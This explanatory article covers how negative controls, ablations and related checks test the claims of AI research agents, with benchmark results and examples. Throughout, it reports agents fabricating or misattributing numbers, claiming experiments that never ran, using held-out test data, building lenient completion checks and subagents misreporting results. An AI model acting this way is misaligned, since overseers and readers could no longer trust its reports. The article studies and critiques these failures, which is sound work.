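# Negative controls for checking the claims of AI research agents

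## What an AI research agent claims, and what a negative control is

An AI research agent uses a language model to design experiments, run them and report the findings with little human help. A negative control repeats the agent's procedure in a setting where the claimed effect should be absent. If the effect appears anyway, something other than the claimed cause can produce it and may explain the original finding. Laboratory biologists use negative controls routinely, and economists and political scientists use similar checks called placebo tests. These controls are useful for checking AI agents' work because agents produce claims faster than people can check them.

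### From question to paper

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it, and not a person, chooses the next action in at least one stage of research. Some agents only propose ideas or only run code, while others carry out the whole research process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does the whole process, The AI Scientist, which works in four phases. In the first, the agent collects research ideas within a field that the user names, drafts an experimental plan for each, and searches the literature to discard ideas too close to published work. In the second, it writes code and runs experiments in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main research plan, and ablations (runs with a part taken out). Each stage after the first starts from the best-performing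 version from the stage before. In the third phase, the agent turns its notes and plots into a conference-style paper, and in the fourth, an automated reviewer scores the paper.

A newer Google agent, described in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), works similarly but explores more branches. It reads up to 100 papers in full, tries candidate ideas in parallel, discards solutions that break the task's rules, and picks the highest-scoring one left. It runs ablations and writes a paper only for that solution. Other agents start from a narrower brief. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), an agent receives a published paper with its code and data and must write a follow-up paper. None of 135 submissions met all the benchmark's conditions.

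### Four kinds of claim

A claim is a stated finding that someone can test, and one sentence in a paper can contain several. For example, an agent might report that an auxiliary training loss raises a small model's test accuracy from 61.0% to 62.4% by improving entity tracking. An auxiliary loss is an extra term in the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Entity tracking means keeping track of which person or object a text refers to.

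The most basic claim is a *measurement claim*, that the two numbers came from real runs of the code the paper describes. This needs checking, because misattributed numbers are common enough in agents' papers that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) is entirely about them. Meng and colleagues require every reported number to trace back to a recorded output, such as an execution log, and their audit reruns the submitted solution and compares the scores.

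The *difference claim* is that the model with the auxiliary loss really does better than the model without it. On a test of 1,000 questions, a gain of 1.4 points is only 14 more right answers, and the standard error of a single accuracy near 61% is about 1.5 points. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values might also end up 1.4 points apart.

The *causal claim* is that the auxiliary loss produced the gain, and did so through entity tracking. The loss might instead have helped by making training steadier, in which case the agent has found a useful trick but explained it wrongly.

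The last is the *discovery claim*, usually implied by the title and abstract, that the result is new, holds beyond this one model and test, and was worth finding. Such a claim can go well beyond the evidence, as it did for A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials that was widely said to have discovered 43 new materials. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that, after a correction to the original paper, the careful reading is that the laboratory made a set of target compounds under stated criteria. Whether any of them was new depends on identifying the products correctly and checking them against existing databases.

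Li arranges scientific claims on a ladder of seven levels, each with the evidence it needs. Support from a model or simulation is one level above a hypothesis and needs baselines, ablations and checks for leakage, which occurs when information about the test answers reaches the method or influences the choice of method. A claim about a causal mechanism is three levels higher and needs interventions and negative controls. Under this scheme, a benchmark gain can support a limited claim about performance without supporting a claim about mechanism. The ladder is a conceptual proposal rather than a finding, and it arguably introduces negative controls too late, since they are just as useful for the simpler question of whether there is any difference at all.

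### Four checks

The word "control" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, distinguish them with an experiment on coffee. To find out what caffeine does to blood pressure, a researcher compares people who drink caffeinated coffee with people who drink decaf. The decaf drinkers are the control group, and the effect of caffeine is defined by comparison with them. People who drink nothing and sit quietly are a negative control. Their blood pressure should not change, and if it rises, something else in the experiment is raising it (Hunter and colleagues imagine live election results on a waiting room television). In the invented example, the 61.0% model is the control group, not a negative control.

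The same paper puts this in symbols. Write Y(w) for the outcome under treatment w. A negative control is then a treatment for which the researcher assumes that Y(w) = 0, where Y measures a change, or a pair of treatments for which the difference in outcome should be zero. For the auxiliary loss, one such assumption would be

Y(loss with scrambled entity labels) − Y(no auxiliary loss) = 0.

A positive control, by contrast, is a run in a setting where an effect is known to exist, and it shows that the procedure can detect one. Hunter and colleagues describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film, which used both kinds of control. Inhibition should be 0% with no compound and 100% with an antibiotic known to work. If either reading is off, the readings for the new compounds may be unreliable too.

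A negative control is run in a null condition, which should match the original in everything except the claimed cause or signal. One way to get a close match is a sham treatment, which resembles the real intervention but lacks its supposed active part. In a brain-stimulation study that Hunter and colleagues discuss, the sham group wore electrodes that carried no current. A poor match can leave a confound, which is another difference between the compared groups that could produce the apparent effect.

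An ablation removes or disables one component to see whether the effect depends on it. Machine learning borrowed the term from the surgical removal of brain tissue. Researchers use ablations to attribute a method's performance to its main parts. Under the instructions for agents in *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for planning ablations, changing a part also counts as an ablation. A counterfactual baseline is the result that the same effort and resources would have produced without the claimed idea.

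| Check | What it tests | For the auxiliary-loss claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control | The difference claim, and the causal claim when only the supposed active part is missing | Scramble the entity labels that the auxiliary loss uses, rerun the whole procedure, and see whether accuracy still rises. |
| Positive control | Whether the procedure could detect a difference of this size | Make a change already known to add about a point of accuracy, and see whether the same comparison picks it up. |
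| Ablation | The causal claim, as far as it concerns the component | Take the auxiliary loss out of the final training recipe, keep everything else, retrain, and see whether accuracy falls back towards 61.0%. |
| Counterfactual baseline | The part of the discovery claim that credits the idea rather than the effort | Spend the same number of runs and the same computing time on tuning the original model, and see how close it gets to 62.4%. |

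The ablation often differs from the original comparison, because an agent that has spent forty runs on its new method has probably changed the learning rate and the length of training along the way, while the 61.0% figure dates from before those changes. The ablation removes one thing from the finished recipe, so the two models share all their other settings. None of the checks in the table can test the measurement claim, which requires logs and reruns, or establish whether a result is new.

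### The dead salmon

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, trace the idea of a negative control to Francis Bacon, who four centuries ago asked investigators to draw up a "table of absence", a check that a property does not appear where it should not. They also recall Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was reading unconscious cues from the questioner. Having someone who did not know the answer ask the question could distinguish arithmetic from cue-reading, which no number of additional correct answers could do.

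In the best-known modern case, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon through an ordinary functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) study, which they reported in 2010 in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. A typical image contains about 130,000 small cubes, or voxels, with a separate statistical test in each. The researchers placed the salmon in the scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel and a small minimum cluster size. They found an "active" cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

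At that threshold, one test in a thousand on pure noise comes out positive, so 130,000 such tests would give about 130 false alarms. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no positive results remained, even after they relaxed the corrected thresholds considerably. The scanner, task and software were the usual ones, but the subject's brain could not respond, so the fault had to lie in the procedure. The fault was common, since 67 of the 260 fMRI studies of the relevant type that *NeuroImage* published in 2008 did not use a correction.

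One scan of one fish shows that the uncorrected procedure can produce a false finding, but not how often it does. Bennett and colleagues address the frequency by citing simulations in which a similar rule (p < 0.005 and at least ten adjoining voxels) found clusters in random noise almost every time. The salmon scan was more persuasive than the simulations. It won an Ig Nobel Prize and, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, considerably changed how researchers think about corrections in fMRI.

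Epidemiologists have since developed a small methodology for negative controls, and the guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* lists two purposes for them, detecting bias and correcting it. The result of a control does not by itself show whether the suspected bias is present. *Negative controls*, a paper on their pitfalls, explains that two opposing biases can cancel and make a control look clean, and that a control can fail because of measurement error rather than the confound the researcher suspected.

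### Null results, replications and flawed claims

A null result occurs when the researcher looks for an effect that might exist in the main experiment and does not find it. The paper by The AI Scientist that scored above the acceptance threshold at a machine learning workshop reported a null result, because the idea it tested had not worked. A negative control is part of the design, whatever the main experiment finds, and should give a null result. When the main result is itself null, the most important check is the positive control, because a procedure too weak to detect anything will also find nothing.

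Replication repeats the experiment where the effect should be present. This guards against chance results. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's view that no isolated experiment can establish a phenomenon, however significant its result. But a faithful repetition also repeats any confound in the original. Five new training runs might all score near 62.4% even if the gain came from better tuning.

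Some recent work uses "negative control" in another sense. *CONFIRM* (2026), a study of AI systems that analyse brain-imaging data, tests its checker with 150 "designed negative controls". These are claims with deliberate flaws, such as randomly permuted diagnoses, and the checker should withhold them. A checker may be an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a claim or paper is sound. Its false-support rate is the share of false or unsupportable claims that it accepts.

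### Why agents raise the need

Convincing output used to be hard to produce, so it was some evidence that someone had done the work. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative models have removed this link, because their training rewards plausible output directly and true output only indirectly. Polishing a paper after the data are collected cannot add evidence about the world. This argument rests more on probability theory than on measurements of agents' papers, but it explains why a reviewer who judges only the finished text is in a weak position.

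Agents can also try many analyses that nobody sees. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals, one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible choices. The first reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported an estimate close to zero (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% interval, in the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060 and so includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had mostly found a less precise analysis. Still, someone who read only one of the two reports would draw a firm and possibly wrong conclusion.

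Selection means trying many analyses or runs and reporting the best without accounting for the rest. It is built into the design of agents that carry forward their highest-scoring version. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore insist that a negative control go through the whole procedure, including the choice of the winner. A related safeguard is sealed test data, which neither the agent nor its selection procedure can see until the claim is fixed.

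Readers can rarely reconstruct any of this afterwards. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and includes a few systems from neighbouring fields. Even a full trace can't show whether an answer came from the data, because that depends on what the agent would have answered if the data had been different. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) points out that no single run can settle this, and proposes running the agent again on altered data, including versions that no longer support any answer.

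Agents sometimes run controls of their own. *EurekaBench* (2026) records cases in which they held a competing factor fixed to rule out another explanation. Relying on this would be unwise, because *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found no model that proposed substantive "no effect" hypotheses as often as human scientists, who rarely propose them either. Somebody therefore has to ask for the control, and cost is no longer much of an excuse for not asking. Fa and Culjak note that an agent that can generate an analysis for almost nothing can generate the attempt to refute it at the same cost.

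## How research run by agents produces false findings

When agents first wrote whole papers, their most striking failure was inventing data. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine learning workshops and had a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run the experiments for ten of them. In about 80% of cases the results were fabricated or invalid, often because the code failed to run and the agent made up numbers. This rate is rough because it comes from only ten hand-picked tasks, and the model is now several generations old. Studies from 2026 find less outright invention and more papers that differ from the underlying work in smaller ways, which are harder to spot.

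### Three gates

*Into the Unknown*, released in October 2026, had nine agents attempt the same fifteen open problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and stated in advance what a successful follow-up would have to show. The agents saw these conditions before they started. They had no time limit, and the organisers restarted them up to five times so that they could improve their work.

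Each submission then went through three gates. The integrity gate tests whether the paper is an honest account of the work, for example whether its numbers trace back to a log. The completeness gate tests whether the required files are there, and the last gate tests whether the result meets the scientist's bar. Each gate has many criteria, and a submission must meet all of them to pass. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as passed if at least three of the four gradings marked it as passed.

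Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity gate. One of those was also complete, and none met the scientist's bar. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity gate on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed it. The newest models met more of the individual integrity criteria than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90%, against 60% for Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra met 98%, against 89% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

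A paper fails if it misses a single criterion, so a submission with a sound main result could fail over a detail. The benchmark therefore also reports how many papers met at least 90% of the integrity criteria. On this measure, GPT-6 Astra rises to 13 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rise to 9 each. The other six agents remain at zero, so their papers failed on more than a single detail.

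Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had never done. Some papers had more than one of these faults. In 23 cases, agents had used held-out test data during development. Only 2 papers presented hard-coded values as computed results.

Many of these errors survived because the agents checked their own work too leniently. The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found lenient checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments listed them at only one. The agent built its completion check from the script's list instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

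### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication*, also from October 2026, re-analyses the benchmark's released judgments and files to find out what kind of failure was most common. The judge found that papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the described method matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. These verdicts suggest that invention was not the most common failure. In typical cases, one paper described 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

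The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the 211 real results, 158 were traceable to the right source, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 were nowhere in the files. Misattributed numbers made up 47 of the 53 unsupported results, or 81% after the researchers corrected for how they had drawn the sample.

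Some of the mix-ups would have changed a reader's conclusion. One paper gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the figure came from the baseline. Another presented a single seed's result as an average over three. A third reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match for that number was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The agent may have invented the six numbers with no source, computed them without saving the output, or taken them from earlier literature.

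A misattributed number misleads readers as much as an invented one, but the remedy is different. An agent would avoid most misattributions if it labelled its result files clearly and filled its tables directly from them instead of retyping the values.

### A checker that uses decoys

Searching the agent's files for the reported number, the obvious automated test, fails because a misattributed number is in the files by definition. A long run also leaves so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. In *Beyond fabrication*, a search of this kind accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers and matched 88% of values that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

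Their own checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around each possible source. It first collects every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported value, leaving out bulk data. It then scores each entry by the words it shares with the paper. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the entry's label, line and file path, the score is

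s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic entries that overlap a little with everything. The number's overall score is the score of its best-matching entry.

Finally, the checker repeats the scoring for ten decoys, which differ from the reported value by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the reported value only if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy.

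Two examples show how the checker differs from a bare search. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the agent's files listed "half_chain_entropy_bits" as 0.87487. This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. A human also labelled this number "wrong source".

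The decoys are in effect a negative control on the checker. A decoy should have no source, so if it scores as well as the real number, the real number's match is probably a coincidence. In a test on further wrong values that played no part in the scoring, the checker certified 18.9% of them without the decoy step and only 1.3% with it. The decoys did not improve precision on the hand-labelled numbers, where most of the precision came from comparing words. This makes sense because a misattributed number is a real entry in the files and can easily outscore its decoys.

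The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable according to the human labels, but it certified only about a third of all the traceable numbers. In the held-out sample, 19 of the 31 results it declined to certify were traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason for a person to check the result but poor evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. All these rates come from one benchmark, and two members of the research team labelled the numbers.

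### A second judge

The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also its highest-scoring agent, so it might have favoured its own work. To test how much the verdicts depended on the judge, *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22.

Both judges still ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents third, so GPT-6 Astra's lead is unlikely to be due only to self-preference. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Nobody has established which judge's assessments of integrity are closer to a human expert's. The original scientists read some of the papers and always agreed with the benchmark's grading on whether a paper had met its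 goal, but they were not asked about integrity. The ranking of the agents is therefore better supported than the figure of 21 passes.

The decoy checker, which uses no language model, partly supports the ranking. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers (though it could process only four of them) and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but between 8% and 17% for every other agent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 14%, despite its high integrity score. The two measures may differ because the judge has only two or three criteria per paper about the source of numbers, and so mainly checks the headline results.

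### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

An agent can report every number correctly and still draw a conclusion that the numbers do not support. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in agents' reasoning in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents that used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas, from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown compounds.

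For a sample of these runs, the researchers turned the record of each run into a diagram. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment and so on, and arrows showed which steps drew on which. Evidence that no later step drew on counted as ignored. Experts who reviewed 25 of the runs agreed with about 96% of the labels.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 labelled tasks, and in 53% they stated a hypothesis that they never tested. In only 26% did they revise a hypothesis because the evidence went against it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound from its spectra. A tool returned a list of 20 candidate structures, including the right one, but the agent guessed structures one at a time and never used the list.

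The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent left at least one piece of evidence unused, though it may have made good use of most of the evidence. The rate was highest (82%) in routine workflows, where an unused output often does no harm, and lowest (60%) in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. The 26% is a share of all labelled runs, so the other 74% may include runs in which the agent had no contrary evidence to disregard.

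The exact figures are also uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper's main table gives rates of 81% for ignoring evidence and 41% for revising a hypothesis after contrary evidence, but a passage in the same appendix gives 88% and 4%. All three models are older than those in *Into the Unknown*. The study is good evidence that the fault is common, but not of how common it is in current agents.

One of its experiments included a negative control. To test whether good reasoning would help agents, the researchers had some continue from part of an earlier successful run. Any extra text might have helped, so they had other agents continue from part of a failed run. In the two hardest kinds of task, giving agents almost all of a successful run raised the success rate sharply, whereas giving them almost all of a failed run cut it to 12% or less. The content of the steps therefore mattered. The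 control also showed that agents given a bad line of reasoning rarely recover from it.

### Weak null results written up as findings

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a different fault in two detailed case studies, which it calls shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing credits to answer each question. The agent could not look up the answers because the original papers were not public. The human authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

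The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help but were weak at deciding what the results showed.

In the study with the lower score, the agent had to design a detector that warns when a tabular model's input no longer resembles the data the model was built for. The agent tried six approaches, mostly on artificial shifts in the data, and rejected them all within fourteen hours. Although it had 110 hours left, it did not change approach again and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

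An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had raised the same objection, that failure with six hand-designed statistics does not rule out success with others. Across fifteen rounds of revision in the two studies, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but never started over.

A negative control would not have helped here, because the experiments had found no effect. A positive control would have been more useful: the agent could have introduced a shift known to leave traces inside the model and checked whether its tests detected it. If they had missed it, their failure to detect other shifts would have been weak evidence that those shifts left no traces. Even if they had detected it, a method other than the six the agent tried might still have found traces of the other shifts.

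Some checks did work. In the other study, on the personas that language models adopt, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own. Its headline claim no longer held, so the agent dropped it. Agents also delegated work to subagents, which misreported results five times. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five errors before the final draft.

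Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A rerun of the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, including experiments too small to support their conclusions, although that agent found a dataset with real shifts. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself, and they would like to include researchers who disagree with them in future rounds.

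### Which failures a negative control can expose

A negative control cannot test a measurement claim, so the first step is to trace the numbers to their runs. For example, if a paper reports the baseline's score as the new method's, rerunning the method on scrambled data will make the effect disappear, as it should, but will not reveal that the reported score is false.

| Failure | Can a negative control expose it? | What else to check |
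|---|---|---|
| The number is invented or comes from another run or metric | No | Trace it to the run that produced it. |
| The paper describes experiments that never ran | No | Compare the paper with the plan and the logs. |
| The paper credits a part that the code never uses | Not usually, but an ablation can, because removing the part changes nothing | Read the code. |
| Test data influenced development | Often, if the method still scores well after the real signal is gone | Look for uses of the test data in the code. |
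| The agent reports the best of many near-identical runs | Yes, if the control repeats the whole selection | Count the runs in the logs. |
| Better tuning or another confound produced the gain | Yes, if the null condition keeps the confound | Give the baseline the same tuning. |
| The agent ignored its evidence | Yes, if it reaches the same conclusion from scrambled data | Read the record of its reasoning. |
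| The experiment was too weak to find an effect | No | Run a positive control. |

In *Into the Unknown*, the most common failures are ones that take tracing or a comparison with the code and logs to detect. This is partly because the benchmark's judge reads the files that an agent leaves behind, which can reveal a wrong number or a missing run. A confound may not show up in those files, because the code and numbers can be correct while the explanation is wrong. The low count of confounds is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

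## What a negative control measures

A negative control estimates the probability that an agent's procedure would produce an equally good result if the agent's claim were false. Logs and code can show that the agent reported its numbers correctly, but they can't show how likely that is. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how much confidence in a claim should depend on this probability.

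### The likelihood ratio

Let T stand for "the claim is true" and C for "the result looks convincing", by whatever test the reader applies. For the invented claim about the auxiliary loss, C might be a gain of at least 1.4 points. The reader sees C and wants to know about T. How far C should move the reader's belief depends on the likelihood ratio,

Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T).

The numerator is the probability that a true claim looks convincing, which statisticians call power. The denominator is the probability that a false claim looks convincing. A positive control gives information about the numerator, and a negative control about the denominator.

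Bayes's rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9:

odds after seeing the result = odds before × Λ.

If ρ is the odds before, the probability that a convincing claim is true is

Pr(T | C) = Λρ / (Λρ + 1).

Statisticians call this probability the positive predictive value. John Ioannidis used it in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false. If Λ is 1, even an impressive-looking result leaves the probability unchanged.

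In the running example of *Phantom Evidence*, a false claim looks convincing 1 time in 50 and a true one 9 times in 10, so the ratio Λ is 0.9/0.02 = 45. If 10% of the ideas an agent tests are right, a convincing result raises the odds that an idea is right from 1:9 to 5:1, a probability of about 83%.

The denominator usually matters more because it can change by a larger factor. Raising power from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 only doubles the ratio, whereas cutting the false-positive probability from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies the ratio by fifty.

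### Reporting the best of twenty

Now suppose the agent runs several independent analyses and reports the best. A false claim looks unconvincing only if every analysis fails to produce a convincing result. If γ is the false-positive probability of one analysis and m is the number of analyses, then

Pr(C | not T) = 1 − (1 − γ)^m.

With γ = 0.02 and m = 20, this comes to about 0.33. The ratio falls from 45 to 2.7, and the chance that the claim is true falls from 83% to 23%, even though the reader of the final paper sees the same result in both cases.

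To include leakage, Kamitani and Shirakawa replace γ with a weighted average,

γ_λ = (1 − λ)γ + λr,

where λ is the degree of leakage, from 0 to 1, and r is the probability that a leaked analysis looks convincing although the claim is false. The table applies their formula to several cases, with a prior of 10% and power of 0.9. The leakage rows use invented values of λ = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

| What the agent did | Chance that a false claim looks convincing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
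|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 2% | 45 | 83% |
| Best of 5 | 10% | 9.4 | 51% |
| Best of 20 | 33% | 2.7 | 23% |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 1.04 | 10% |
| One analysis, some leakage | 7% | 13 | 60% |
| Best of 20, some leakage | 76% | 1.2 | 12% |

Holding the power at 0.9 slightly understates the evidence for the agent's claim, because a true claim also gets twenty chances to look convincing. If the power rises to nearly 1, the ratio for the best of twenty is 3.0 and the chance that the claim is true is 25%, so the correction changes little here.

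### Why the control must rerun the whole procedure

Suppose the agent tried twenty versions of its auxiliary loss. A researcher scrambles the entity labels, retrains only the winning version and finds no gain. A gain of 1.4 points had one chance to appear by luck in this control, but twenty in the agent's search. In the running example, such a control would measure a false-positive rate of 2%, while the rate for the agent's real procedure is 33%.

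Kamitani and Shirakawa call a control shallow if it covers only the last step of the procedure. A whole-procedure control gives the agent the scrambled labels from the start, lets it try its twenty versions and pick a winner, and judges that winner by the same standard as the original. A permutation test, which shuffles labels to find out what chance alone produces, is also shallow if it covers only the last step.

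*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured how searching for a better analysis affects the false positive rate. The treatment effect was removed from a set of experiments, so any significant result was a false positive. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments, with ten rounds to search for a better way of adjusting the estimate, and saw the p-value after every round. Their first attempts, made before any search, gave false positives in roughly 5% to 8% of experiments, against an expected 5%. This rose to between 9.6% and 12.5% after they searched on the complete data. A control that skipped the search would have missed about half of the problem.

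These figures also show why counting attempts is a poor substitute for running the control. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. By the formula above, a rate of 9.6% to 12.5% corresponds to only two or three independent tests, presumably because the ten analyses used the same data in similar ways. The whole-procedure control measures the combined effect directly, so nobody has to work out how many independent tests the attempts are equivalent to.

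A negative control needs to include the agent's write-up too. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex answer yes-or-no questions about eleven datasets, on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the original data and 100 times after shuffling every column, with small changes to the wording or the variables. One question was whether having children makes extramarital affairs less likely. In one run on the shuffled data, the agent's regression gave p = 0.87, which is no evidence of a link, but the agent misread it and answered 80. A control on the regression alone would have missed this error. In other runs, the agent tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one.

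Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" was poorly supported in six of the eleven datasets. In five of the six, the agent's average answer on the real data was already "no", so the control cast doubt on an average "yes" in only one. In that dataset, on class sizes and school performance, the average was a weak "yes", but the answers varied so much that they overlapped substantially with those on shuffled data. Someone who runs the agent only once is more likely to be misled, because every dataset had at least one run that gave a "yes".

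### How many null runs are enough

A few clean null runs prove little. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p is the value at which such luck becomes too unlikely to believe. With α = 0.05, for 95% confidence, this means solving (1 − p)^n = α, which gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

At least 59 clean runs are needed to bring the bound below 5%. For n = 59 it is 4.95%, and for larger n it is close to 3/n. The last column of the table below again uses a power of 0.9 and a prior of 10%, and assumes the worst case, in which the false-positive rate equals the bound.

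| Null runs, all clean | Upper bound on the false-positive rate | Chance that the claim is true, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 18% |
| 10 | 26% | 28% |
| 20 | 14% | 42% |
| 59 | 5% | 67% |
| 149 | 2% | 83% |
| 299 | 1% | 91% |

With one false positive in 59 runs, the bound rises to about 8%, and getting it back down to 5% takes 93 runs in all. Fixing the number of runs in advance is therefore important, since a researcher who keeps adding runs until the bound looks good is selecting in the same way as the agent. Showing that a procedure is unreliable can take far fewer runs. If three of the first five null runs produce a convincing result, the procedure is clearly unreliable.

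The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Runs on the same scrambled copy of the data share its accidental patterns, so each run should use a fresh scramble. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for the effective number of correlated results, n / (1 + (n − 1)c), where c is the correlation between any two. They apply it to successes, but it is a rough guide for null runs too. With a correlation of only 0.1, 59 runs count as about nine independent runs.

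Cost can be a serious obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues allowed their agent $3,000 of model use for each research question, so 59 null runs would cost $177,000. Doing 59 runs is easy when the analysis takes an agent a few minutes, but for a week-long project a researcher may have to do only a handful and accept a loose bound, or run the control on a smaller version of the whole procedure, which tests only that version.

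### Images from brain activity

The main example in *Phantom Evidence* is the reconstruction of images from brain activity. A volunteer looks at a photograph in an fMRI scanner, a statistical model translates the recorded activity into image features, and an image generator turns those features into a picture. The pictures can look realistic, but a modern generator makes realistic pictures from almost any input.

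Kamitani and Shirakawa use assumed numbers to illustrate the problem. If a picture looks realistic 95% of the time when it carries information from the brain and 90% of the time when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. A realistic look would raise a 10% prior that the picture carries such information to only 10.5%. A harder test of the same picture is to use it to pick the original photograph out of 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90. Passing this test would raise the 10% prior to 91%.

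Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, ran a negative control on a published method for reconstructing the photographs a volunteer had seen. The method's developers had generated five images for each photograph and shown the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test photographs, so that the brain data no longer carried information about what the volunteer had seen. They then repeated the procedure, including the choice of the best of five, and still obtained convincing pictures. Choosing the best image involved leakage as well as selection, because it used the original photograph. The demonstration consists of examples, so it shows that the procedure can mislead but not how often.

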